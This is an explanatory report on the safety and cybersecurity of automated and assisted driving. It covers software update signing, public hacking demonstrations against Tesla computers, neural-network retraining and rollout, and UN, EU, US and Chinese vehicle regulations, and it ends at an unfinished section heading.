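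The car should check the signature on an update in the same way before installing it. A signature shows who released the software and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software works. Tesla's faulty release of October 2021 would have passed a signature check because it did come from Tesla.

Attackers can also exploit a flaw in genuine software while it is running. Isolating the car's systems from each other limits the damage. For example, a gateway between the infotainment system and the driving computer might let a navigation destination through but block a braking command. However, the driving computer must be able to command the brakes, so anyone who controls it can send commands that look genuine. The steering controller can reject a clearly unsafe command, such as a sharp turn at 120 km/h, but the brake controller can't reject all emergency braking because the car sometimes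 needs it.

Some manufacturers also encrypt the network's weights. Tesla's cars download the weights encrypted and keep the decrypted copy in protected memory inside the neural-network accelerator. Encryption makes the network harder for competitors to copy. It also makes adversarial patterns harder to design, because attackers without the weights may have to design them on other networks, and most patterns that Wang and colleagues designed that way failed on production cars. Signatures matter more for safety than encryption, because stealing a network doesn't change how it drives but altering it can.

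Intrusion detection looks for signs that someone has got past the other defenses. If a control unit normally sends 100 messages a second and 150 arrive, another device is probably imitating it. Deciding how to respond is harder, because even rare false alarms add up across a large fleet, and an emergency stop for each would be dangerous. It makes more sense to block the suspicious messages, alert the manufacturer and stop the car only on strong evidence of an attack.

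If an attacker takes control of the main computer through a flaw, a backup with the same software and connections probably has that flaw too. A small computer that can only stop the car, with its own software and no wireless link, is much harder to reach.

### What public attacks have reached

Security researchers have broken into Tesla's computers several times, but most of the public demonstrations stopped short of the driving functions:

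| Demonstration | Access | What the researchers reached | Driving functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU Berlin, infotainment, 2023 | Physical | Infotainment and paid features | Not reached |
| TU Berlin, Autopilot, 2023 | Physical | The driving computer's code, data and keys | Computer reached, no driving commands shown |
| Pwn2Own Vancouver, March 2024 | Wireless, from nearby | An internal vehicle network | Messages sent, no steering or braking shown |
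| Pwn2Own Automotive, January 2026 | USB port | Infotainment | Not reached |

The TU Berlin team first attacked the infotainment system. Just Auto's *German students hack into a Tesla Model 3* reported that this attack needed physical access to the car. The researchers then gained root access, or full administrator rights, to the driving computer by disturbing its supply voltage, according to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023). They could extract code, user data and a key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers.

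The attack also worked on AI4, almost unchanged, because Tesla had added no new countermeasures. Kühnapfel and colleagues succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts on one chip, or about 0.5%, but their automated equipment made 33 attempts a second, so they succeeded about every six seconds. They could also obtain the key that protects the network's weights, although the chip's most basic keys seemed safe. They recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware slots, where software can use but not read them.

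This is the most serious of the demonstrations in one respect, since root access to the driving computer could plausibly let someone change how the car drives. The threat to traffic is limited because the attack requires physical access, and a person with that much time alone with a car could also damage its brakes. The greater danger is indirect, because someone who has the code can search it for flaws that work remotely, and someone who has the weights can design adversarial patterns using the real network. The same access can help crash investigators recover camera recordings without relying on the manufacturer.

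Pwn2Own contests pay researchers for previously unknown security flaws. At the first automotive contest, in January 2024, the French team Synacktiv broke into a Tesla twice, including one attack on the infotainment system, according to Hackread's *Hackers Crack Tesla Twice, Rake in $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Automotive* (2024). Two months later, the team used a single flaw in a Tesla control unit to gain control of the vehicle's CAN bus, the shared wiring on which control units exchange messages, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024 Day One Results* (2024).

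Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) appears to describe the same flaw. It was in software that handles messages from the tyre-pressure sensors, and an attacker within wireless range could exploit it without logging in. Tesla fixed it in firmware version 2024.14. A flaw in handling tyre-sensor messages can therefore give an attacker access to the car's internal networks. But a Tesla has several networks, and the 2026 contest rules offered $200,000 for control of the vehicle network and $300,000 for the chassis network. Being able to send messages on the vehicle network doesn't prove that an attacker could operate the brakes.

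*Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the only successful attack on a Tesla in January 2026 was another by Synacktiv, through a USB port. It earned $35,000, the basic prize for that target. The Zero Day Initiative had offered an extra $100,000 for controlling a CAN bus and $200,000 to $500,000 for breaking into the Autopilot computer, but nobody won either prize.

That is mildly reassuring, but contestants had only three attempts of ten minutes each, and the rules excluded most physical attacks, including the kind that worked in Berlin. Someone with a remote attack on Autopilot might also prefer to keep it secret. Childs reported that the contest uncovered 76 flaws, up from 49 in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results* (2025). Most of the 2026 entries targeted chargers and separately sold infotainment units, so the increase is weak evidence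 about driving computers.

### What the cybersecurity rules require

UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 1, 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. A manufacturer must meet two requirements before it can sell a new type of car under the regulation.

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and handle risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer then needs approval for the vehicle type, for which it has to assess the risks, protect the car against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on the highest risks. It has to refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment or testing is inadequate.

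After the sale, the manufacturer also has to monitor cars for attacks, keep data that helps investigators reconstruct any attack, and report to the authority at least once a year. These duties last until no car of that type is in use, which could be decades for a popular model.

The regulation mostly does not specify how strong the protection must be. It requires "proportionate" measures and repairs within a "reasonable timeframe", without giving a number of days. This lets the rules keep up with new attacks, but two authorities could judge the same car differently.

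Countries already disagree about dividing responsibility between authorities. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a German report of a case in which one authority certified the management system and another approved the car, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that one authority do both. Britain objected because many manufacturers work with several authorities, but in May the two countries and three others made a joint proposal on the subject.

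ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, gives manufacturers a way to organise this work. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, links the standard to Regulation 155. Engineers who use the standard identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes, and rate each risk by its impact and the attack's feasibility. Unlike a chip's failure rate, feasibility can change overnight, for example when someone publishes a working attack.

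The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know, so following it is a common route to approval but not a legal requirement. Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain that approval. The manufacturer therefore has to pass security requirements on to its chip and software suppliers, usually through contracts.

### Why a small retraining can change behaviour anywhere

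Suppose a robotaxi fails to recognise a row of cones. The developer adds similar scenes to the training data and trains the network a little further. This corrects the error but also changes weights the network uses in other scenes.

A much simplified network might detect a lane closure from three features: how orange the objects are, how evenly spaced they are and how far they extend into the lane. Each feature has a weight of 0.3, and the network reports a closure if the weighted sum exceeds 1. Cones that close a lane and have a value of 1 for every feature score only 0.9, so the network misses them. Retraining raises each weight to 0.4, so the same cones score 1.2 and the network reports the closure.

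A row of bright orange flags beside the road has values of 2, 1 and 0. Its score also rises from 0.9 to 1.2, so the car now brakes for flags it used to ignore, although the new training data contained no flags. In general, if retraining changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the output f for another scene b changes by about:

∇f(b) · Δw

Here ∇f(b) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight in that scene. The output stays the same only if it doesn't depend on the changed weights or their effects cancel out. With billions of weights, nobody can tell by inspection which scenes' outputs will change. Training only part of the network limits which weights change, but it can still affect the output in any scene that relies on that part.

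### Testing and releasing a new network

After updating a network, the developer has to rerun old tests as well as run new ones. In a regression test, the old and new networks process the same recorded scenes. Developers need to compare the results scene by scene, because a new network that fails fewer scenes overall may still fail some that the old one handled correctly. For example, if the old network fails 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails 80, the new one may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30, some of which may involve pedestrians.

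Recordings can't show how traffic would have reacted to a different decision, so the new network also has to drive in simulation and on test roads. These tests should run the version meant for the car on the car's own chip, where its accuracy and speed may differ. Even then, an update may not solve the problem, as with Waymo's June 2026 fix for closed freeway lanes.

Releasing an update to a small group of cars first limits the damage from errors missed before release, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose a new network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours of driving. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would make ten such mistakes a day. If the manufacturer starts with 10,000 cars, they would make one every ten days on average, and there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 30 days. For a mistake 100 times rarer, reaching the same 95% chance would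 take more than eight years, although the full fleet would make that mistake every ten days on average.

The first group of cars to receive an update also has to be varied, since 10,000 cars in California provide little evidence of how it performs in snow. Waiting leaves the other cars exposed to the danger the update is meant to remove, so an urgent security fix may justify a faster release than a new network that only makes the car drive more smoothly.

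The new network can also run in the background while the old one drives. The car records cases in which they disagree, and no one is exposed to the new network's mistakes. Running both needs spare computing power, which a car may lack if its current network already uses all of the chip's capacity.

A common design keeps two copies of the software so that a faulty update can be undone. The car installs the update over the inactive copy, restarts from it and returns to the old copy if the new one fails its checks. These checks catch an update that won't start, but not a neural network that starts normally and then misjudges cyclists. In that case, somebody has to notice the problem and order the return to the old copy.

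Rollback can also help attackers, because old software still has a valid signature. Regulation 155 lists attacks that reinstall an old version to bring back a known flaw. The manufacturer therefore has to allow a return to the last safe version while blocking older, vulnerable ones.

### When an update needs a new approval

Regulation 156 is meant to ensure that a car still complies with its approval after its software changes, as Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains. The European Union has made the regulation part of whole-vehicle approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a manufacturer to record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect, and whether those systems still meet their approval requirements, and to confirm that the update passed its tests.

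The manufacturer must tell the owner what an update changes and which functions will be unavailable during installation. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the car must prevent driving until the installation has finished. Zastrow notes that the car should be able to restore the previous version if an update fails.

Whether an update needs further approval depends on its effect on the car. The manufacturer has to check whether the approved description is still accurate, whether the old test results still apply and whether a changed function affects the approval. A new map icon would normally not affect the approval, but raising the top speed of an automated driving function clearly would.

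A retrained network is harder to classify because its behaviour can change even if the description of the system does not. Since retraining can change behaviour in any situation, old test results are weak evidence of how the new network will behave. A careful manufacturer would repeat the approval tests and discuss the results with the authority, even if only a small share of the weights had changed.

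Authorities also need to know which software a car has. Manufacturers can use a software identification number for each regulation that applies. The number for steering, which Regulation 79 covers, begins with "RX79", according to UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*. Amendments to Regulation 156 became binding on June 4, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a paper on the unresolved question of when updates to cars already on the road need such a number. Another proposal would let manufacturers get separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered.

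### One update, every car

A random hardware fault usually disables one car, but a bad update puts the same error in every car that installs it. This fleet-wide common-cause failure may appear everywhere at once, for example on the first snowy morning of winter. Requests for remote help would then pile up, as they did during San Francisco's power cut.

If the main and standby computers in a car receive the same faulty neural network at the same time, neither can safely replace the other. A manufacturer could leave the standby on the previous version for the first few weeks, provided the two versions can work together and the old one doesn't have the safety flaw that the update fixes. A small computer that only has to stop the car needs new software less often, so the manufacturer can update it separately and keep at least one tested way of stopping the car while the new network is still unproven.

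## Rules for driver-assistance systems and the designs they lead to

The main rules for driver-assistance systems don't require a second computer that can stop the car, because they treat the driver as the backup. A Level 2 system may shut down after a fault as long as the driver has time to take over. In exchange, the carmaker must design the system to check that the driver is paying attention, give clear warnings and limit how sharply it steers.

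ISO 26262's grades show roughly how much hardware this saves. Suppose a fault ends steering assistance on a motorway, with severity S3 and exposure E4. If nobody is ready to steer, controllability is C3 and the three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. If almost any driver could cope, controllability is C1 and the total is 8, which gives ASIL B. ASIL B allows ten times the rate of dangerous hardware failures, and a carmaker may be able to meet that limit with one computer.

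### Faults and limits under UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems in the European Union and other countries that apply it. A system must always meet a requirement that begins "the system shall", while "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it can't succeed. The system must always detect and respond to failures, but it only has to aim to avoid collisions, so the driver has to deal with the cases it can't handle.

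A driver-assistance system must detect electrical failures and other problems, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. It must then stop assisting safely, gradually if possible, and show the driver a warning. If the failure affects only one feature, such as lane changing, the others may continue. The rules specify this behaviour but let the carmaker choose the hardware, so one computer can be enough if the steering assistance fades out slowly enough for the driver to react.

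The manufacturer also has to declare the system's operating limits, such as speed, weather and type of road. The system must aim to detect when it exceeds a limit, then notify the driver and stop assisting in a controllable way. If it can't detect a limit, the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't make driving unsafe. A carmaker that relies on cameras therefore has to either build a detector for sun glare or justify leaving it out. The US investigation of Tesla's system also concerns how well it detects conditions such as glare.

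Limits on steering give the driver time to correct the system's mistakes. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of at most 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. With some exceptions, the system may steer a car with a sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s², which may increase by no more than 5 m/s² per second, averaged over half a second. A wrong command at these limits would take a car 1.9 metres wide from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane to the lane line in about one second. Without the limit on how fast the acceleration increases, it would take 0.7 seconds.

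Drivers need about 2.5 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, so these limits mainly help those who already have their hands on the wheel. Engineers can enforce the limits in the steering controller, which then rejects sharper commands from the neural network. The regulation sets no numerical limit for braking and requires only that deceleration remain "manageable" unless safety requires harder braking, so carmakers have to decide how hard the system may brake when it might be wrong.

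The regulation names no sensor for lane changes, but its rules determine how far the car must be able to detect vehicles behind it. If the rear sensors detect nothing in the next lane, the system has to assume that a fast vehicle is just at the edge of their range. That vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line, or come closer than the car travels in one second. With v as the car's speed and vr as the speed of the approaching vehicle, the range needed is:

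(vr − v) × 0.4 + (vr − v)²/(2 × 3) + v × 1

A car travelling at 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h needs a rear sensor range of 5.6 + 32.2 + 22.2 = 60 metres. At 60 km/h it needs 87 metres. A carmaker that fits a cheaper sensor with a range of 60 metres therefore has to block lane changes below 80 km/h on that road.

### Watching the driver

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the latest permitted times are:

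| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | After 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | After 5 s |
| Stronger warning | 10 s later | 3 s later |
| Car begins to stop itself | 10 s later | 10 s later |
| Total | 25 to 30 s | 18 s |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres before it first warns a driver who is looking away, and 650 metres before it begins to stop. Manufacturers may make the warning come earlier. If the car has had to stop itself more than once on a trip, the system must prevent the driver from switching it back on until the car is next started.

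A look at the road can count as renewed attention after only 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer has to take measures against drivers who keep glancing away. In practice, gaze detection needs a camera facing the driver and a neural network to interpret its images, so this part of the regulation comes closest to prescribing hardware. Gaze detection can't identify a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, a limitation acknowledged in the regulation's introduction.

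A car needs a working computer to stop itself when the driver is unresponsive. If the car can also propose or start lane changes, it must be able to move to a slower lane or the hard shoulder of a motorway when this is safe. The driver and the computer are each other's backup, and the regulation doesn't require anything further to stop the car if the computer fails while the driver is asleep.

### From hands on to hands off

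The original regulation left system-initiated manoeuvres for later. The first set of amendments, the 01 series, allows the system to start manoeuvres and to skip asking the driver to hold the wheel, as UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) summarises. These amendments became binding on September 26, 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

The 02 series goes further and lets a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group that campaigns for safer roads. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the 02 series in June. Countries have six months after notification to object, so it can't take effect before December 2026.

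Some governments questioned the pace of new versions. According to minutes in UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked at a January meeting whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway raised a similar question and warned that the new version might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the group that drafted the new version replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. At the time, the 01 series had been binding for less than four months, too short to learn much from cars on the road.

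Hands-off driving also reduces the hardware savings. A driver who first has to reach for the wheel needs longer to correct a steering fault. If this changes the controllability class from C1 to C2, steering assistance moves from ASIL B to ASIL C.

A proposed supplement to the 01 series would allow cars to travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel, according to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026). A later UNECE document defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier or other separation from oncoming traffic, and no level crossings or junctions. The UN working party sent the supplement to a vote in November. A car would have to detect what kind of road it is on to use this permission, so a carmaker may need detailed maps as well as cameras.

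### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's supervised driving system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, but Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted a provisional approval on this basis on April 10, 2026, and that twelve EU countries have since recognised it. ETSC objected in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system's functions appear to go beyond even the 02 series.

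EU countries may vote on whether to approve Tesla's self-driving technology across the bloc at a meeting on December 15, 2026. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that this meeting was originally due on December 1. The countries held no vote at two earlier meetings. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the vote fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months, according to Jakobi.

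Germany's transport minister supports EU approval of Tesla's software (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). France, previously one of the main critics, announced on December 4 that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). The two countries have about a third of the EU's population, so approval looks likely but isn't certain.

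To win this support, Tesla tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. It also reduced how far the car can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, a change RDW approved in November, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). On a road with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h and cuts the braking distance nearly in half.

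The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The reset brings the system closer to meeting Regulation 171, which forbids a default setting above the speed limit. All these changes affect software and behaviour, and none of the reported conditions concerns whether one half of Tesla's AI4 computer can take over from the other.

The evidence for the approval is substantial but mostly not public. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority made more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It also checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data. After the approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

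That distance is too short to judge the risk of fatal crashes. At roughly the Dutch average of one road death per 200 million kilometres, the expected number of deaths over 24 million kilometres is 0.12. RDW also doesn't define a relevant incident. It called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems when it announced the approval, but "at least as safe" in a later explanation. Neither comparison shows that drivers are safer with the system than when they drive attentively without it.

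### Who learns about crashes

Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority as soon as practical of any crash it learns of in which someone needed medical help or an airbag deployed. This applies if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. It must also report at least once a year on how far cars drove with the system, how often the system shut down because of a fault, and how often a car stopped because its driver didn't respond. RDW temporarily requires Tesla to file these reports monthly.

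Approval authorities can exchange information on incidents through a shared database, and UNECE's *UN R171* (2025) describes new guidance for it. It is less clear who analyses the data when other countries recognise the Dutch approval. According to ETSC, RDW told a meeting in July that it would contact the country concerned and discuss the situation. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine such crashes and publish their findings.

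Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required manufacturers in the United States to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or deployed an airbag. NHTSA publishes much of this data.

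A driver can take over and still crash because of what the system did, so it matters how long after the system switches off a crash still counts. The limit is 30 seconds in the US order and 5 seconds in the UN rule for initial notification. If the system switches off on its own and the driver crashes eight seconds later, only the US order covers the crash. Both rules lead carmakers to record when the system was on and to transmit that record after a crash, but neither specifies the recorder.

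The US reports don't include how far cars drove with the system on, so they can show a pattern, such as crashes into parked emergency vehicles, but not a crash rate. The UN's yearly reports do include distance, but the public doesn't normally see them.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks them once they are in use. No federal standard covers Level 2 systems specifically, so a carmaker can release a system without showing NHTSA how that system monitors drivers. If NHTSA finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, it can require a recall.

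In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver's attention, without changing the car's computer. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

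This approach gets new features to drivers sooner and lets the regulator judge them by how they perform in real traffic. But other road users bear the risk while the regulator gathers evidence. Under the European approach, regulators can find some problems earlier, but this depends on how well a single authority tests a system whose software keeps changing.

### What the US braking standard requires of sensors

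NHTSA issued a separate federal standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, in 2024. It covers nearly all new passenger cars and light trucks, whether or not they have a Level 2 system. As issued, it gives most manufacturers until September 1, 2029, to comply. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, challenged it in court in January 2025.

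In the tests, a car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes too lightly. It must avoid pedestrians at up to 65 km/h, including in darkness with either low or high beams. Outside the tests, the system must also brake when the car is about to hit another vehicle at speeds up to about 145 km/h, but it doesn't have to prevent the collision.

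The sensors must recognise an obstacle at least one stopping distance away. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the results are:

| Test | Speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Range needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, no help from the driver | 80 km/h | 11 m | 31 m | 42 m |
| Stopped vehicle, driver brakes too lightly | 100 km/h | 14 m | 48 m | 62 m |
| Pedestrian, day or night | 65 km/h | 9 m | 20 m | 29 m |

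At 100 km/h, a car travels another 28 metres if it warns the driver one second before braking. If a sensor can reliably recognise a stopped car only within 60 metres, the computer and brakes together have 0.42 seconds to respond. The Sony Honda computer's average of 296 milliseconds would leave about 0.12 seconds for the brakes to build up force. A carmaker with such a slow main path would need a faster separate path for emergency braking, or sensors with a longer range.

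The standard sets performance requirements and lets the carmaker choose the sensors. The night test is the most likely to change that choice, because a camera that recognises pedestrians well by day may need better low-light performance, brighter headlights or added radar. The standard also includes tests for false alarms, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars and must not brake hard. These tests prevent a carmaker from passing by making the system brake at every doubtful object.

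### China's planned standard

China is preparing a mandatory standard for what it calls combined driver assistance, which corresponds to Level 2. The industry ministry published a draft for comment in September 2025 and proposed that the standard take effect on January 1, 2027. At the UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country was still developing the standard and was watching Regulation 171 closely.

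The draft distinguishes systems that stay in one lane, systems that can also change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. It requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, record data about the system's operation, and undergo tests on tracks and public roads. As in Europe, carmakers would have to show that a system behaves safely before selling it, but could choose their own chips and sensors. They would have to test a route-following system in more varied traffic than a lane-keeping system.

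A binding standard would hold all carmakers in China, the world's largest car market, to the same minimum requirements for driver monitoring. This would include Tesla, which began releasing its supervised system to some cars there on December 4, 2026, according to Claims Journal.

### Can people do the job the law gives them?

ETSC argues that people become less attentive as a system improves, and then have to intervene in a split second when it fails. The introduction to Regulation 171 describes the same danger. This inattention can cancel out the benefit of a better network. For example, if a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the driver misses one mistake in 100, one mistake goes uncorrected every 100,000 hours. If a better network makes a mistake only once in 10,000 hours, but drivers trust it so much that they miss one in ten, the rate of uncorrected mistakes is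 the same.

Some drivers appear to stop supervising altogether. A US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep (Popa, 2026). These cases suggest that the monitoring can fail to keep drivers attentive, but they don't give a rate among the system's many users, and the European version differs from the American one. Other drivers do intervene, since Wang and Zhou recorded thousands of takeovers from Level 2 systems, but such recordings can't show how often drivers should have intervened and didn't.

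GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time* reports Tesla's claim that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with the system on than with manual driving alone. A Reuters investigation concluded that the evidence is weaker than Tesla claims, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Drivers may use the system more on easier roads and take over when traffic becomes difficult, which would make it look safer than it is. A fair comparison needs similar cars, drivers and roads. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC says independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance systems already required in the EU.

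RDW relies on strict driver monitoring. If the monitoring works, it deals well with drivers who read or fall asleep, but less well with drivers who watch the road without thinking about it.

The driver works best as a backup when the computer detects its own fault, because the car can then sound a warning and fade out its steering while the driver takes over. If the network misses a pedestrian, there is no warning, and the driver has to notice both the pedestrian and the car's failure to brake. It is therefore reasonable to rely on the driver instead of a second computer, but not instead of independent emergency braking. Regulation 171 requires such braking and doesn't allow the assistance system to switch it off. However, it doesn't require the two to run on separate chips, so one fault could disable both.

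### Adversarial patterns and power

None of these rules requires a test with an adversarial pattern on a sign, vehicle or road. Regulation 171 requires protection against unauthorised changes to the system's hardware and software, and the UN's separate cybersecurity rules cover attacks on the car's electronics. A sticker on a sign or a patch on the road can mislead the system without altering any of these. The rules leave the driver to correct the resulting error, even though a road patch can act too fast for the driver to respond.

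The rules also set no limit on how much power a driving computer uses. They affect power only indirectly, because a car needs enough computing capacity to pass the braking tests and monitor its driver. A carmaker can meet these requirements with a computer that draws 72 watts or one that draws 1,000.

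## Rules for automated driving systems: proving that the car can fail safely

From Level 3 upwards, regulators can no longer rely on a driver to watch the road, so someone has to show that the car can handle its own failures. Most regulators let the manufacturer decide how many computers to use and ask for evidence that the design works.

### Handing back control under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first binding international rule for a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which suited traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

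When the system detects a fault or reaches one of its limits, it issues a transition demand, a warning that the driver must take over. The warning must become stronger within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, in most cases decelerating at no more than 4 m/s².

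| Speed | During the 10 s warning | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m in 4 s | about 200 m in 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m in 9 s | about 520 m in 19 s |

If the computer fails at 130 km/h, something else may therefore have to drive the car for 19 seconds, but the regulation does not require a second computer. The system must check itself continuously. The manufacturer can design the system to respond to a fault by running only in part, switching to a separate backup or turning off the automated function, and must justify that choice to the approval authority.

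The rules also include an exemption for severe failures, such as the loss of an essential control unit. The car may then begin stopping at once, and the system may fall short of the other requirements as long as it aims to return control safely. A manufacturer could try to use this exemption instead of fitting a backup, but it would have to show that such failures are very improbable. That would be hard to show with a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, because a million cars that each use the system for an hour a day would lose one computer a day.

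Regulation 157 also covers errors that occur when no component has failed. A single perception malfunction should not create a hazard, and the manufacturer has to show how its design prevents such hazards.

### The legal status of the 2026 UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems of all kinds, including those in cars without a steering wheel. The two sets have largely the same technical content but belong to different treaties.

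Draft UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It is not yet in force. The rules were expected to take effect in about a month when UN News published *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the United Nations (2026) did not formally notify countries of the draft until July 30. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of adoption, although a country can agree to the regulation and delay applying it.

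Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States and China, and creates no direct duties for manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of a new GTR into national law, and to explain in writing if it cannot. The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

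### What the manufacturer has to show

Both UN texts rely less on tests with fixed limits than on the manufacturer's processes, its safety case and its reports from the road.

The processes make up a safety management system, which a company uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and control changes. The system has to cover the car from development to the end of its use, with periodic independent internal and external audits. An audit can show that engineers review every retrained network before release, but not that the network recognises a closed lane.

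Evidence about the car itself comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits. The evidence has to cover nominal situations such as following traffic, critical ones such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and failures. For failures, the same amendment calls for the manufacturer to state whether the car uses fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or removal of the automated function.

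*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish features that depend on a fallback user from those that don't. In the first group, the car must check that the user is available before handing over control. If nobody responds, it must reach a mitigated risk condition without help. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a comment by SAE that both groups must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operational design domain (ODD). The car therefore must not plan to stop in a fast lane, even if someone is in the driver's seat.

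After a collision, the car must stay still unless a road safety agent directs it to move, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' group. A Cruise robotaxi that followed this rule would not have dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some places, which is a fair point about motorways.

The car must also record data about safety-related events. A late amendment called for images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the main computer failed, the images would show what preceded the failure but would end well before the car finished a 25-second pull-over. The recording is also useful only if the recorder keeps working after the main computer fails.

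Once cars are in use, the manufacturer must notify authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on serious ones and report periodically on wider trends. The Alliance considers the thresholds too low because they could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. SAE, by contrast, reads the text as leaving a gap. If a car reaches its stopped state, SAE reads the rules as not requiring the manufacturer to report conflicts with other traffic on the way there. Repeated near-collisions during safe stops, which would be early evidence of a weak backup, could then go unreported.

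Authorities do not yet have final guidance on how to apply these rules. The UN working party may vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### One branch of a safety case

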